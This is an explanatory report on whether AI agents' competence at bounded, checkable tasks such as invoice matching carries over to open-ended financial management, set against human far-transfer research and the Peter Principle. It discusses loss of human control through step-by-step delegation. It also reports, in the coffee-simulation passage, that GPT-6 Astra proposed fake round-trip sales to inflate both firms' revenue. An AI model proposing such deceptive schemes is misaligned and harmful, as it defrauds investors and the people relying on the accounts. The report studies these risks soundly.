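# Does competence in narrow agentic tasks transfer to open-ended autonomous agency?

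## What counts as a narrow task, and what counts as open-ended agency?

An AI agent is a computer system that works towards a goal in repeated steps, using tools and responding to the results, whereas a simple chatbot gives one answer and stops. Companies use agents to repair software, handle customer requests and process paperwork. Developers train and test them mostly on bounded jobs whose results a program can check. It is not yet known whether skill at such jobs also brings the ability to choose goals, plan and act well over months without close direction. The answer affects which tasks a company can sensibly give an agent. It also affects safety more broadly, since people could lose control of AI systems by giving them more authority each time they perform well.

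### How an agent works

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model can only produce text, so a second piece of software, the harness (or scaffold), lets it act. The harness sends the model an instruction and a list of tools, reads the reply, runs whichever tool the reply specifies, adds the result to the record and prompts the model again. The loop ends when the model submits its work or uses up its budget. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) uses a plain harness like this for a simulated coffee trade. Each reply contains a short note and exactly one terminal command. When the history fills 85% of the model's memory budget, the model summarises the business so far and continues from the summary.

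A test of an agent therefore measures the model and harness together, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, notes in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The guide also distinguishes an agent's report from the outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. That database is part of the agent's environment, the real or simulated setting in which it acts. The environment includes what the agent can observe, the actions it can take and, in training or testing, the rules for scoring them.

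Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and score. The model attempts a task many times, a checker scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal settings so that the actions behind high scores become more probable. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, set this against the older practice of training on single answers, where the model sees one prompt, writes one reply and receives one score. An agent passes through a series of situations, observes only part of each, and changes the next one by what it does. It may earn a reward for completing the task, smaller rewards for progress along the way, and otherwise nothing. Training aims to maximise the expected value of

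R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where Rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

A computer can run the tests on a piece of software thousands of times at little cost. No comparable test can score a decision to borrow money for a new factory, because the effects take years to appear and mix with the effects of everything else the company did. Developers therefore have good reason to train agents on tasks that are cheap to check, and the resulting skills come from a small part of the work people do.

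### Narrow tasks and open-ended agency

A narrow agentic task has multiple steps, a set goal, a limited set of tools and a result that someone can check. Anthropic's working standard for a good test task is that two experts in the field would independently agree on whether an attempt passed. Narrow tasks can be long and difficult. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, covers self-contained, well-specified software problems that take skilled people many hours. METR cautions that its "time horizon" expresses the difficulty of tasks in human working time, not how long an agent can act alone. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one long task.

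Open-ended agency is the ability to set subgoals, find problems, allocate resources and correct course over long periods when neither the task nor success is fully specified. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) puts something close to this at the top of its scale of goal complexity, where an agent can generate its own goals and interpret underspecified ones. But *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) notes that an agent's design or standing instructions always constrain the goals it sets, however vague those instructions are. Its experiment gave an existing model the means to invent its own tasks. The agent proposed and solved tasks and reused what it had stored from earlier runs, but its tasks became repetitive and its behaviour depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

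Five features distinguish narrow tasks from open-ended agency: who sets the goal, how long the work lasts, whether anyone can check success, whether the agent can undo its mistakes, and whether other people or agents respond to what it does. Each is a matter of degree and can change without the others. Translating a novel takes months and has no single correct result, but the translator can revise every sentence until the book goes to print. An auction bid takes seconds and either wins or loses, but the bidder cannot take it back and rivals respond immediately. A task can therefore be narrow in some respects and open-ended in others, so describing a task as "more open-ended" requires specifying which feature has changed.

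### From matching invoices to managing the money

The features change as an agent takes on broader work in a company's finance department. It might start by matching invoices, then run accounts payable (the office that approves and pays the company's bills), and eventually manage all of the company's finances.

| | Matching invoices | Running accounts payable | Managing the finances |
|---|---|---|---|
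| Who sets the goal | The instruction states it | Staff set it; the agent must find the rules and exceptions | Owners give a broad aim; the agent sets the subgoals |
| How long it lasts | Minutes | Weeks and months | Years |
| Whether anyone can check success | At once, against the records | In part; some errors surface only in an audit | Late, and with much room for dispute |
| Whether the agent can undo mistakes | Yes, until the entry has effects | Often not, once money has left | Rarely |
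| Who responds | Almost nobody | Suppliers, colleagues, fraudsters | Lenders, investors, competitors |

Matching means comparing a supplier's invoice with the purchase order and the record of goods received. If items, quantities and prices agree, the agent approves the invoice. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models that anyone can download, many of them small, on twenty-four synthetic tasks, including work of this kind. Ten of the fifteen completed each of the two easiest finance tasks when all the information was right from the start. When one piece of information was corrected partway through, six of those ten failed one task and seven failed the other. This small change exposed the difference between following a procedure and keeping track of a situation. Each model had only one run per condition, so some of these failures may be due to chance, but no model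 failed either task without the correction and then completed it with the correction.

The goal can also become less definite while the result stays easy to check. In an exercise from *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a model must build a system that flags suspicious invoices for a customer. The customer has never stated the rule for flagging them, so the model has to draw it out. Scoring is still mostly mechanical, because 80% of the mark comes from comparing the system's output on sixty invoices with the correct labels.

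Running accounts payable, unlike matching invoices to purchase orders, requires noticing when the procedure itself is wrong. *TRACE* (2026) describes an agent handling a $45,000 invoice. Its written procedure treats anything under $50,000 as routine, although company policy now requires the purchasing department to review invoices above $25,000. The supplier database returns a flag calling for that review, but the procedure does not mention the flag, and the agent ignores it. The agent then correctly finds that the invoice matches the purchase order and records a successful match, wrongly approving an invoice that needed review.

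Accounts payable also moves money, and *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) observes of agents that buy data with their own digital wallets that revising the answer later does not undo a settled payment. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, not of whoever approves it, so a manager's signature may prevent a bad transfer but cannot make the transfer easier to recover. The agent also needs some way to handle doubt about what it has already done. Zhu and colleagues tested this by returning an unclear reply the first time an agent tried to change a record. Agents completed 67 of the 180 runs in which the change had gone through, but only 14 of the 180 in which it had not. After 235 of the 310 unclear replies, they neither successfully looked up the affected record nor successfully repeated the action. With a payment, assuming success can leave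 a supplier unpaid, and repeating the order without checking can pay the supplier twice.

Managing a company's finances also requires deciding what deserves attention. Han, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, put agents in charge of a simulated lending company for 132 months, starting with $15 million in cash. Each month the agent could close the books, try to raise money or do nothing. Closing the books gave an accurate picture of the company but used up the month's only action. Borrowed money arrived one to six months after a successful request, and the agent could not see that a downturn was coming. Agents reached the end without running out of cash in only 16% of runs, while two experienced finance professionals using the same tools always did. Two models failed in ways that had little to do with arithmetic. One did nothing in 99% of months, and the other made repeated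 forecasts but never closed the books.

Those models date from March 2026 or earlier, and agents have improved considerably since. At the end of 2026, the strongest agents often finish well-specified software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They can also keep a small simulated business going. In Sugiura and colleagues' simulated coffee trade, each firm starts with $7,000 and buys, sells and negotiates for 90 days. As coffee roasters, Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned $15,925 on average and GPT-6 Astra earned $14,369, compared with $3,163 for a simple program that follows fixed rules. Three of the eight models did worse than the program. The simulation is still far from open-ended, because it lasts only 90 days and gives the agents a stated aim, to maximise net income.

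### Competence, disposition and permission

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines capabilities as what a system can do under ideal conditions, propensities as what it tends to do in real use, and permissions as the authorisations it holds. In plainer words, these are competence, disposition and permission. An agent with the competence to run a finance department may have no disposition to try, and may lack the necessary permissions, such as passwords.

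More competence normally helps, but a disposition such as caution can be too weak or too strong. A payments agent, for example, can be so cautious that it keeps honest suppliers waiting, or so reckless that it pays fraudsters. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models this difference. It starts from a standard model of competence, in which the chance of success is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a is the steepness of the change and σ is a curve that climbs from 0 to 1. For a disposition, θ is instead the disposition's strength, and the paper multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), and rescales the product to peak at 1. Success is then likely only when θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. In the paper's experiments, measurements of competence and disposition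 together predicted performance better than measurements of either alone.

The contrast is sharper in the coffee simulation, where GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned similar profits but differed in conduct that profits don't measure. When Sugiura and colleagues gave two rival roasters a revenue target, GPT-6 Astra proposed that the firms sell goods back and forth at inflated prices so that both could book the revenue. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every such proposal.

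People decide how much an agent may do without supervision. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which designers intend an agent to operate without its user. A developer can require a highly capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one do simple arithmetic unsupervised. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) likewise attributes an agent's autonomy to how people configure the system rather than to the tools it has. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turn the distinction between capability and permission into a company procedure. Reviewers first assess what an agent can do, which limits how much authority it can be given. They then choose the level they will allow, on a scale from "hands on", where a person starts every action, to "mind off", where people set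 policy and the agent does the rest.

Moving the invoice agent to accounts payable changes its permissions but not its competence. It may also bring out dispositions that nobody could observe before, because the agent had no access to money and so could not misuse it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds too little evidence to determine whether the capabilities and propensities of today's systems would scale and generalise to a loss of human control.

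### Three claims that sound alike

The claim that skill at narrow tasks leads to general autonomy can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

- **Training transfer** is a causal claim: training on one task improves performance on another. To test it, a researcher could train one copy of a model on matching invoices, leave an identical copy alone, and compare the two at managing cash.
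- **Predictive transfer** is a statistical claim: a score on one task forecasts performance on another. The test is to measure many agents at both matching and cash management and see whether the same ones do well.
- **Accumulation by delegation** is a claim about organisations: handing over one task after another eventually adds up to general autonomy. Here the thing to examine is the company, and whether anybody in it still directs the work.

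Suppose practice at matching invoices teaches any model to check records before acting, which makes it a slightly better manager of cash. Then training transfer holds. But if every developer has trained on invoices and every agent on the market scores 99% at matching, the score no longer distinguishes good managers from bad ones, so predictive transfer fails. And if staff still decide each month what the agents work on, delegating tasks to them has not made them autonomous either.

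Predictive transfer can occur by itself when models with greater general ability do better at everything. A model's score on invoice matching would then help predict how well it manages cash, even if extra training on invoices didn't improve its cash management and staff still made all the important decisions.

Tasks can accumulate without any single agent being versatile. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists separate agents for capturing invoices, matching them, settling disputes, chasing missing receipts, assigning tax codes and detecting fraud. A company might install all of these, add others for borrowing and forecasting, and add one more to set priorities among them, until no person directed its finances. Each agent could have learned its own job without benefiting from practice at matching. The matching agent's score would be a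 poor guide to how well the whole system worked, because the worst failures could occur where one agent hands work to the next.

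## Does practice at one task make people better at unrelated tasks?

Psychologists have tested for more than a century whether practising one task makes people better at others. Near transfer is improvement on a task that closely resembles the practised one. It is common; someone who learns to drive in one car can soon drive another. Far transfer is improvement on a task that shares little on the surface with the practised one, as when learning Latin supposedly makes a pupil better at mathematics. Open-ended work keeps producing unfamiliar problems, so how well narrow practice prepares people for it depends largely on far transfer.

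### Shared elements

An old argument for teaching difficult subjects is that they strengthen general abilities such as attention and memory. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested whether practice at one task improves performance on others. In one experiment, people guessed the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres and learned the true area after each guess. They became much more accurate, but improved less at judging other shapes of similar size. In another experiment, people practised marking every word that contained both *e* and *s*, and took tests on related tasks, such as marking misspelled words, before and after the practice.

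Skill was uneven even within a single task. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres when guessing an area of 41, but only 3.1 for an area of 42. Each figure came from about ten guesses, so one such gap could easily be luck. But in four of the six sets of guesses that Thorndike and Woodworth checked, there were far more large gaps than luck could plausibly explain.

Thorndike and Woodworth tested only six people in the first of these studies, but argued that practice at any task improves performance at another only where the two have identical elements, which could be facts, methods or habits. For example, people who had learned that a certain rectangle measured 49 square centimetres could compare a triangle with it. One participant noticed a tendency to guess too low and corrected for it with other shapes as well.

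The theory explains why near transfer is common and far transfer rare, since similar tasks share more elements. But "element" is loosely defined, so whenever practice at one task improves performance at another, someone can find a habit or principle the two share and credit the improvement to that. The theory makes a testable prediction only if researchers specify the shared elements in advance.

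### Nine kinds of distance

"Far" is a loose term too. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, attribute much of the long argument over far transfer to researchers comparing quite different things under that name. They separate nine dimensions along which transfer can occur, three concerning what a person learns and six concerning the setting.

| Dimension | What can vary |
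|---|---|
| Learned skill | A fixed procedure or a general principle |
| Performance change | Greater speed, greater accuracy or a better approach |
| Memory demands | Using a skill on request, or having to remember it and see that it applies |
| Knowledge domain | The subject, such as bookkeeping or medicine |
| Physical context | The place, such as a classroom or an office |
| Temporal context | The time since learning, from minutes to years |
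| Functional context | The purpose, such as coursework, a job or play |
| Social context | Working alone or with others |
| Modality | The form of the task, such as a written test or a practical job |

Suppose a bookkeeping student learns to check bills against receipts and does so correctly in an exam. Ten years later, as a trustee of a charity, the same person asks to see the receipts before approving a payment. The subject is almost the same, but the time, place, purpose and people are different, and nobody has prompted the trustee to check. A student who goes straight from a memory exercise to a reasoning test faces a bigger change of subject but almost no change in time or place.

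Because of these differences, Barnett and Ceci think it is misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer. Other researchers have done so anyway, mostly for transfer to tests that differ in content from the training exercise and are taken soon after it.

### Training memory

Much of this research concerns working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and manipulate it for a short time. In a typical exercise, a person watches a sequence of items and says whether each one matches the item two places earlier. People with better working memory also tend to reason better and do better at school and at work, so supporters of this training hoped that improving working memory would improve all of these.

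Hundreds of experiments have tested this and similar hopes, most of them small. A meta-analysis combines such experiments by averaging their results, with more weight on the more precise ones. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, went a step further with a second-order meta-analysis, which combines the averages from several meta-analyses. Their data covered 21,968 people and 1,555 separate effects. For each effect they calculated

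g = [(gain of trained group − gain of control group) ÷ SD] × [1 − 3/(4N − 9)]

where SD is the standard deviation of scores before training, a measure of how widely people differ, and N is the number of participants. The last term slightly reduces the results of small studies, which otherwise come out too high. On an IQ scale, where the standard deviation is 15 points, a g of 0.30 would be a gain of 4.5 points.

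A second-order meta-analysis also estimates how far the averages truly differ from one another:

true variance = observed variance between averages − variance expected from chance

with zero as the minimum. Sala and colleagues had four averages for the effect of working-memory training on other memory tasks: 0.45 for typically developing children, 0.55 for children with learning disabilities, 0.20 for adults and 0.29 for older adults. The observed variance was 0.0112, and chance alone would produce about 0.0028, so roughly three quarters of the variation was real. For far transfer, such as to tests of reasoning or language, the same four groups gained 0.13, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.13. These averages are closer together than chance alone would usually leave them, so the estimate of true variance is zero.

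Two other problems can make training look better than it is. The first is a placebo effect, in which people who take a course may expect to improve and try harder on the final test. Researchers can reduce this effect by using an "active" control group, which does another demanding activity instead of nothing. The second is publication bias. Small studies with disappointing results often remain unpublished, so the small studies that do appear tend to report large effects. One correction plots each study's effect against its standard error (a measure of its imprecision), fits a line, and extends it to a standard error of zero to estimate what a perfectly precise study would have found.

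Sala and colleagues ran three main models, with and without these safeguards. The first estimated near transfer from working-memory training across 99 groups of participants. The second estimated far transfer from the same training across 119 groups. The third extended the second to 233 groups by adding training in video games, music, chess and "exergames", which combine mental games with physical exercise.

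| Average effect (g) | All studies | Corrected for publication bias | Active controls only | Active controls, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working-memory training, near transfer | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Working-memory training, far transfer | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| All programmes, far transfer | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Gains on similar tasks (near transfer) shrink but remain, while the already small gains on unrelated tasks (far transfer) disappear. Sala and colleagues doubt that even the near transfer reflects better memory, because people may just have learned strategies that suit memory tests. Their reasoning did not improve, as it should have if their working memory had really increased.

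Correcting for publication bias involves some judgement. Where the evidence of an effect was weak, Sala and colleagues generally chose the estimate closest to zero, which favours their conclusion. But their conclusion hardly depends on this correction, because active controls alone reduce the estimate of far transfer to 0.03 or 0.04. There is much less evidence about some individual programmes. Only three groups in the chess studies had active controls, and their average effect was 0.05 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.25), so these data cannot rule out a modest benefit from chess.

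### Why chess players are cleverer than average

*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017), an earlier paper by two members of the same team, covers children and young adolescents. It reports overall gains in mental and school skills of 0.34 standard deviations from chess lessons, 0.16 from music lessons and 0.12 from working-memory training. Gains were smaller in better-designed experiments. Music pupils gained 0.25 compared with children who did nothing special, but only 0.03 compared with children who did another activity. For working-memory training the figures were 0.18 and 0.05. Only one chess study compared pupils with children who did another activity, and it found a gain of 0.10.

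Sala and Gobet report that chess players score half a standard deviation higher than non-players on mental tests, and that stronger players score higher than weaker ones. Self-selection can account for this predictive transfer without any training transfer. Suppose chess has no effect on intelligence, but children who reason well win more games and so keep playing. After ten years, the remaining players will be cleverer than average.

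Chess players mostly gain knowledge of chess from practice. Experts recognise tens of thousands of arrangements of pieces, which lets them see quickly what matters in a position. No other activity uses those arrangements, so identical-elements theory correctly predicts that much of a chess master's skill does not transfer to other tasks.

### The dispute over music

Bigand and Tillmann (2021), in *Near and far transfer*, argue that music is an exception. They reanalysed a 2020 meta-analysis by Sala and Gobet, which covered 54 studies of music lessons for children and found an average benefit of 0.18, falling to 0.06 against active controls. Bigand and Tillmann noticed that some of the control children had practised almost exactly what the final test measured. In several studies, the controls trained with the sounds of language, and then both groups took a test on those sounds. If both groups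 did equally well, music lessons would have helped as much as direct practice, so the lack of a difference would be weak evidence that the lessons do nothing.

Bigand and Tillmann removed 21 of the 254 effects for this reason. They also removed studies that had not tested the children beforehand and a few results that had an unusual influence on the average. The remaining effects averaged 0.234, close to the 0.26 and 0.28 in two other recent meta-analyses. Bigand and Tillmann point out that homework has an effect of about 0.29 on school achievement, so a benefit of this size can be worthwhile from a cheap and enjoyable activity.

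Their objection to the control groups is a good one, and it also applies to the music studies in the 2019 analysis. But the figure of 0.234 still mixes comparisons against active controls with comparisons against children who did nothing special, so placebo effects may account for part of it. Bigand and Tillmann found no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of comparison, but a real difference can easily go undetected in small studies. A clear benefit against active controls alone would be stronger evidence.

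Gobet and Sala argue in *Cognitive training* that a few successful training studies do not establish that some programmes work while others fail, because chance would produce such successes even if far transfer never occurred. They illustrate this with 30 imaginary studies of job satisfaction and commitment to an employer, whose results a computer drew at random from a population with a correlation of 0.33. The correlations range from −0.10 to 0.56, and 19 of the 30 are statistically significant. A reader can easily find patterns in them, such as stronger results in large organisations, but these patterns are due only to chance.

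This also partly answers Barnett and Ceci. If the kind of training or test made a large difference, the pooled far-transfer results should vary by more than chance, and Sala and colleagues found that they did not. However, the pool covers a limited range of programmes, most of them fairly short, with tests given immediately after training. Uniform results within that range do not rule out far transfer outside it, so Sala and colleagues go too far when they call the lack of generalisation "an invariant of human cognition".

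### What schools and statistics lessons can do

School is a longer and more varied kind of training. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 142 estimates from more than 600,000 people and found that each additional year of education raises intelligence scores by about 1 to 5 IQ points.

Cleverer pupils tend to stay in education longer, so a simple comparison of people with more and less schooling would run into the same problem as a comparison of chess players with everyone else. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob therefore used only studies with one of three designs:

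- **Earlier scores.** Some studies tested people both before and after their education diverged. Researchers could then compare people who had started with similar scores.
- **Changes in the law.** In the 1960s, Norway added two years of compulsory schooling at different times in different municipalities. One study compared the men's later scores on military tests and estimated a gain of about 3.7 points per year.
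- **Birthday cut-offs.** Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school are almost the same age but differ by a year of schooling. A study of more than 12,000 Israeli children found that a year of school raised scores about twice as much as a year of age.

The gains appeared in every broad mental ability the studies tested, and they lasted. In the studies with earlier scores, people took the later test at an average age of 63.

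Some of this may be near transfer, because schools teach reading, arithmetic and vocabulary, and many of the tests draw on them. In the birthday studies, 38 of the 86 estimates came from tests of material that schools teach directly. But only one of the 26 estimates in the studies with earlier scores did, so direct teaching of the test material cannot be the whole explanation. Pupils may also learn habits that help with any written test, such as concentrating on an abstract question for its own sake, and those habits would be shared elements too.

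Sala and colleagues argue that if years of schooling raise general ability only a little, a few weeks of memory games can hardly do more. This is a fair argument against memory games, but the same evidence counts against the stronger claim that training never has broad effects. A gain of 1 to 5 points from a single year of schooling is neither trivial nor confined to one subject.

Even very short lessons can have broad effects if they teach a principle that applies widely. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, taught people the law of large numbers, which implies that a large sample usually reflects a population better than a small one. After brief training, people used statistical reasoning more often and better on everyday problems. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Education and a Civil Society* describes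 lessons of less than an hour that use urns filled with coloured balls, and gives an example of the kind of problem they help with. Catherine has an excellent meal at a restaurant and is disappointed when she goes back. She might suspect that the chef has left, but a single excellent meal is a small sample and probably a lucky one, so the next is likely to be worse even if nothing has changed.

Longer training of this kind also seems to work. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett studied graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry. Training in psychology and in medicine had large effects on the reasoning of students in those two fields.

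Urns and restaurants have nothing in common on the surface, so this looks like far transfer. It also fits identical-elements theory if a principle can be an element. Fong and colleagues suggest that people already have a rough, intuitive version of the law of large numbers, and that teaching can improve it in every subject at once because it isn't tied to any one of them. Most of what a chess player learns is not general in this way. What people practise may therefore matter more than how difficult it is, and an hour on a widely useful rule may help them more with unrelated tasks than a year of hard work on a specialised skill.

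### Knowing a solution and failing to use it

A person can also know the right principle and not think to use it. The best-known demonstration uses a puzzle about a doctor whose patient has a stomach tumour. The doctor cannot operate, but has a ray that can destroy the tumour. At full strength the ray also destroys the healthy tissue in its path, while at low strength it harms neither the tissue nor the tumour. The solver must work out how the doctor can destroy the tumour and spare the tissue.

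The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at the same time. Each ray passes harmlessly through the tissue, and their combined strength destroys the tumour where they meet. Few people think of this without help.

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) first had people read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, all mined so that a small group can pass but a large force will set off the explosives. The general divides the army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they reach the fortress together. The story parallels a problem in which a doctor must treat a tumour with rays. The fortress corresponds to the tumour, the small groups to weak rays, and the roads to the directions from which the doctor can aim them.

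In one experiment, 76% of people who read this story and heard that it might help found the solution, compared with 8% of people who read no story. Other participants read a version in which the general sends small groups down the same roads to stage an impressive parade. He uses the same method, but his problem is less like the doctor's, and only 49% of these participants found the solution.

The next test checked whether people who knew the story would use it without prompting. Gick and Holyoak had people memorise the fortress story and two irrelevant ones, in what seemed to be a memory experiment, and then gave everyone the doctor's problem. Of the participants told that one of the stories might contain a hint, but not which one, 11 out of 12 (92%) found the solution. Of those who were not told about a hint, only 3 out of 15 (20%) did, and two of the three gave incomplete answers and said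 they had not considered using the stories.

Forgetting cannot explain the difference. Gick and Holyoak divided the fortress story into 43 statements. The group with the hint remembered 32 of them, and the group without it remembered 34. Twelve of the 15 people without the hint said they had not thought of using the stories.

The groups were small, but later work has found the same pattern. According to Pedone (2001), in experiments with this problem, typically about 10% of people solve it without a story, about 30% solve it after reading the story, and roughly another 50% solve it after a hint. Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that a hint helped significantly.

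How often people make the connection unprompted depends on the circumstances. When Gick and Holyoak left out the two irrelevant stories, 43% of participants found the solution before receiving a hint, and 76% had found it by the end. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that beginners in statistics or programming often work from earlier examples in the same subject, but that people connect subjects that look different much less often. Trying to solve a problem first may sometimes make people more alert to useful information, but not reliably. Christensen and Schunn (2005) found more unprompted use when people came across a useful analogy after trying the problem. Gick and Holyoak found no advantage to that order with the doctor's problem, where 35% found the solution right after reading the story, compared with 41% of those who had read the story first.

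These experiments also show why far transfer is hard to measure. If researchers had tested only the group without a hint, they would have concluded that most people had learned nothing useful from the story. The group with a hint showed that almost everyone had. A low score on an unfamiliar task can therefore mean either that a person lacks the relevant idea or that they have it and don't see where it applies. A teacher can fix the second problem with a one-sentence hint, but in open-ended work there is often nobody who can give one, because nobody yet knows which past experience is relevant.

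### Short courses and long careers

Nearly all of this evidence consists of scores on tests and set problems. Sala and colleagues counted only results from immediately after the training, because too few studies had followed people for longer. A typical group had about 20 participants, but reliably detecting an effect size of 0.30 would take about 175 per group. The research on schooling follows people for decades, but its outcome is still a test score. In the radiation experiments, the experimenters had already found the problem and described it clearly before asking participants to solve it.

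The training experiments did not test whether practice at set tasks makes people better at open-ended work, such as running a department or a business. They also did not test whether twenty years of varied work might have effects that a few weeks of exercises cannot. Studies of promotions and of company founders address these questions more directly.

Tests of immediate performance can also miss transfer that appears only later. Thorndike and Woodworth acknowledged in 1901 that practice at one task might leave people no better at another but help them improve at it faster, and that their experiments had not tested this. The school superintendents in *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* similarly wanted their pupils to be able to "learn for themselves" after leaving school. A new manager, for example, usually has months to learn the job, and earlier experience could shorten that time considerably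 even if it made no difference on the first day.

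## Does doing well in one job predict success in a broader one?

Promotion is the closest human parallel to moving from narrow tasks to open-ended responsibility. A salesperson sells products to customers and can see the total each month. A sales manager decides who covers which customers, how to coach weak sellers and what to do when the whole team falls behind, and may wait months to find out whether a decision worked. A firm that promotes its best salesperson relies on predictive transfer, and so does anyone who gives an AI agent more authority because it did well on bounded tasks.

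### The Peter Principle

Laurence Peter and Raymond Hull's satirical book *The Peter Principle* (1969) made fun of firms' habit of promoting people who are good at their current jobs. Benson, Li and Shue (2019), in *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, quote the book's central claim: "in a hierarchy, every employee tends to rise to his level of incompetence". People who also do the next job well are promoted again, until they reach a job they do badly and stay there.

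Lazear (2003) argued in *The Peter Principle* that people would do worse after promotion even if firms chose perfectly. If a firm promoted everyone who tossed three heads in a row, about one person in eight would be promoted. If those people tossed three more times, about seven in eight would fail to repeat the result, although their ability hadn't changed. Performance at work also depends partly on luck, and people who meet a high standard for promotion have usually had better luck than most. Their luck is only average afterwards, so their performance falls. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

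Lazear's model has an easy job and a difficult one. A worker's output is α + β(A + ε) in the easy job and γ + δ(A + ε) in the difficult one, where A is lasting ability and ε is luck. Since α is larger than γ and δ is larger than β, weak workers produce more in the easy job and strong workers produce more in the difficult one. The two are equal when ability is

x = (α − γ) ÷ (δ − β)

In one of Lazear's examples, workers belong in the difficult job if their ability is above 2, but the firm sees only a score that adds ability and luck together. If luck varies as much as ability does, then on average half of any apparent advantage is luck, and the firm should promote only people who score above about 4. If luck varies only a tenth as much, a score barely above 2 is enough. The firm should therefore require a higher score when luck matters more. The people it promotes will still do worse afterwards,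 but on average they belong in the difficult job.

The same mathematics applies if ε is a talent for one particular job. A fine professor may have a gift for research that is no help in running a faculty. The people a firm promotes for their talent at the old job have only average talent for the new one. Those not promoted tend to have less talent for the old job than the group that started in it, so they look incompetent too.

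People may also work harder while they are competing for promotion. The later performance of those who were passed over helps separate these explanations. If luck decided who was promoted, they should improve, because their bad luck will end. If talent for the old job decided it, they should perform as before. If everyone was making a special effort to win promotion, they should get worse, as the winners do.

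Lazear takes the rarity of demotions as a sign that most promotions are correct. This is weak evidence, since demotion is humiliating and a firm may keep a mediocre manager in the job to avoid making them resentful.

### How much of an advantage survives

A short calculation shows how large the fall can be. Suppose that performance in each job is measured in standard deviations from the average, and that the two are related in a straight line. Then

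expected score in new job = r × score in old job

where r is the correlation between them. If r is 0.3, a worker two standard deviations above average in the old job has an expected score of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 in the new one. This worker was ahead of about 98% of colleagues and can now expect to be ahead of about 73%. "Average" here means how the whole workforce would do in the new job if everyone moved up.

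| Correlation between the jobs | Expected score in the new job | Chance of being below average | Chance of being at least two standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 42% | 4% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 26% | 7% |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 7% | 16% |

The chances in the last two columns assume that scores follow a bell curve. Even with a correlation of 0.6, about five out of six of these outstanding workers will stand out less in the new job. But if the firm knows nothing else about its workers, the top performer is the best choice whenever the correlation is above zero. A fall after promotion doesn't show that someone else would have done better.

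In a work-sample test, a job applicant does a piece of the actual job, such as repairing a machine or drafting a letter. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett et al., 2022) estimates the correlation between these tests and later job performance at 0.33, compared with 0.54 in an influential 1998 review. A correlation of 0.33 leaves much of the variation in performance unexplained, even when the test closely resembles the job and the role doesn't change. A firm considering a promotion has more evidence than one hiring a stranger, because it has seen months or years of the employee's work, but that work was in a different job.

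### When the best salespeople become managers

Benson and colleagues tested whether firms pass over better candidates, using data from a company whose software calculates sales staff's pay. The records covered 38,843 salespeople at 131 American firms between 2005 and 2011, and 1,553 of them became managers. The researchers compared each person's sales with those of others at the same firm in the same month.

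Managers are harder to measure, because one who inherits a strong team will look good. Benson and colleagues therefore estimated how much each manager changed the sales of the people in the team:

log(1 + sales) = worker + manager + firm and month + experience + error

The "worker" term is a salesperson's usual sales across all their managers, and the "firm and month" term adjusts for good and bad months at each firm. If people regularly sell more than usual under one manager, the extra sales are credited to that manager.

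Firms were more likely to promote strong sellers. In an average month, they promoted 0.23% of salespeople. Doubling a person's sales relative to colleagues raised the monthly chance of promotion by 0.074 percentage points, or about a third. Being the top seller in a team added 0.66 points beyond the effect of the sales themselves.

The strong sellers then tended to be worse managers. Among people who became managers, a doubling of earlier sales was associated with 6.1% lower sales per subordinate. This relationship is weak. Earlier sales account for less than 2% of the measured differences between managers (a correlation of about −0.13), and the estimate is statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level.

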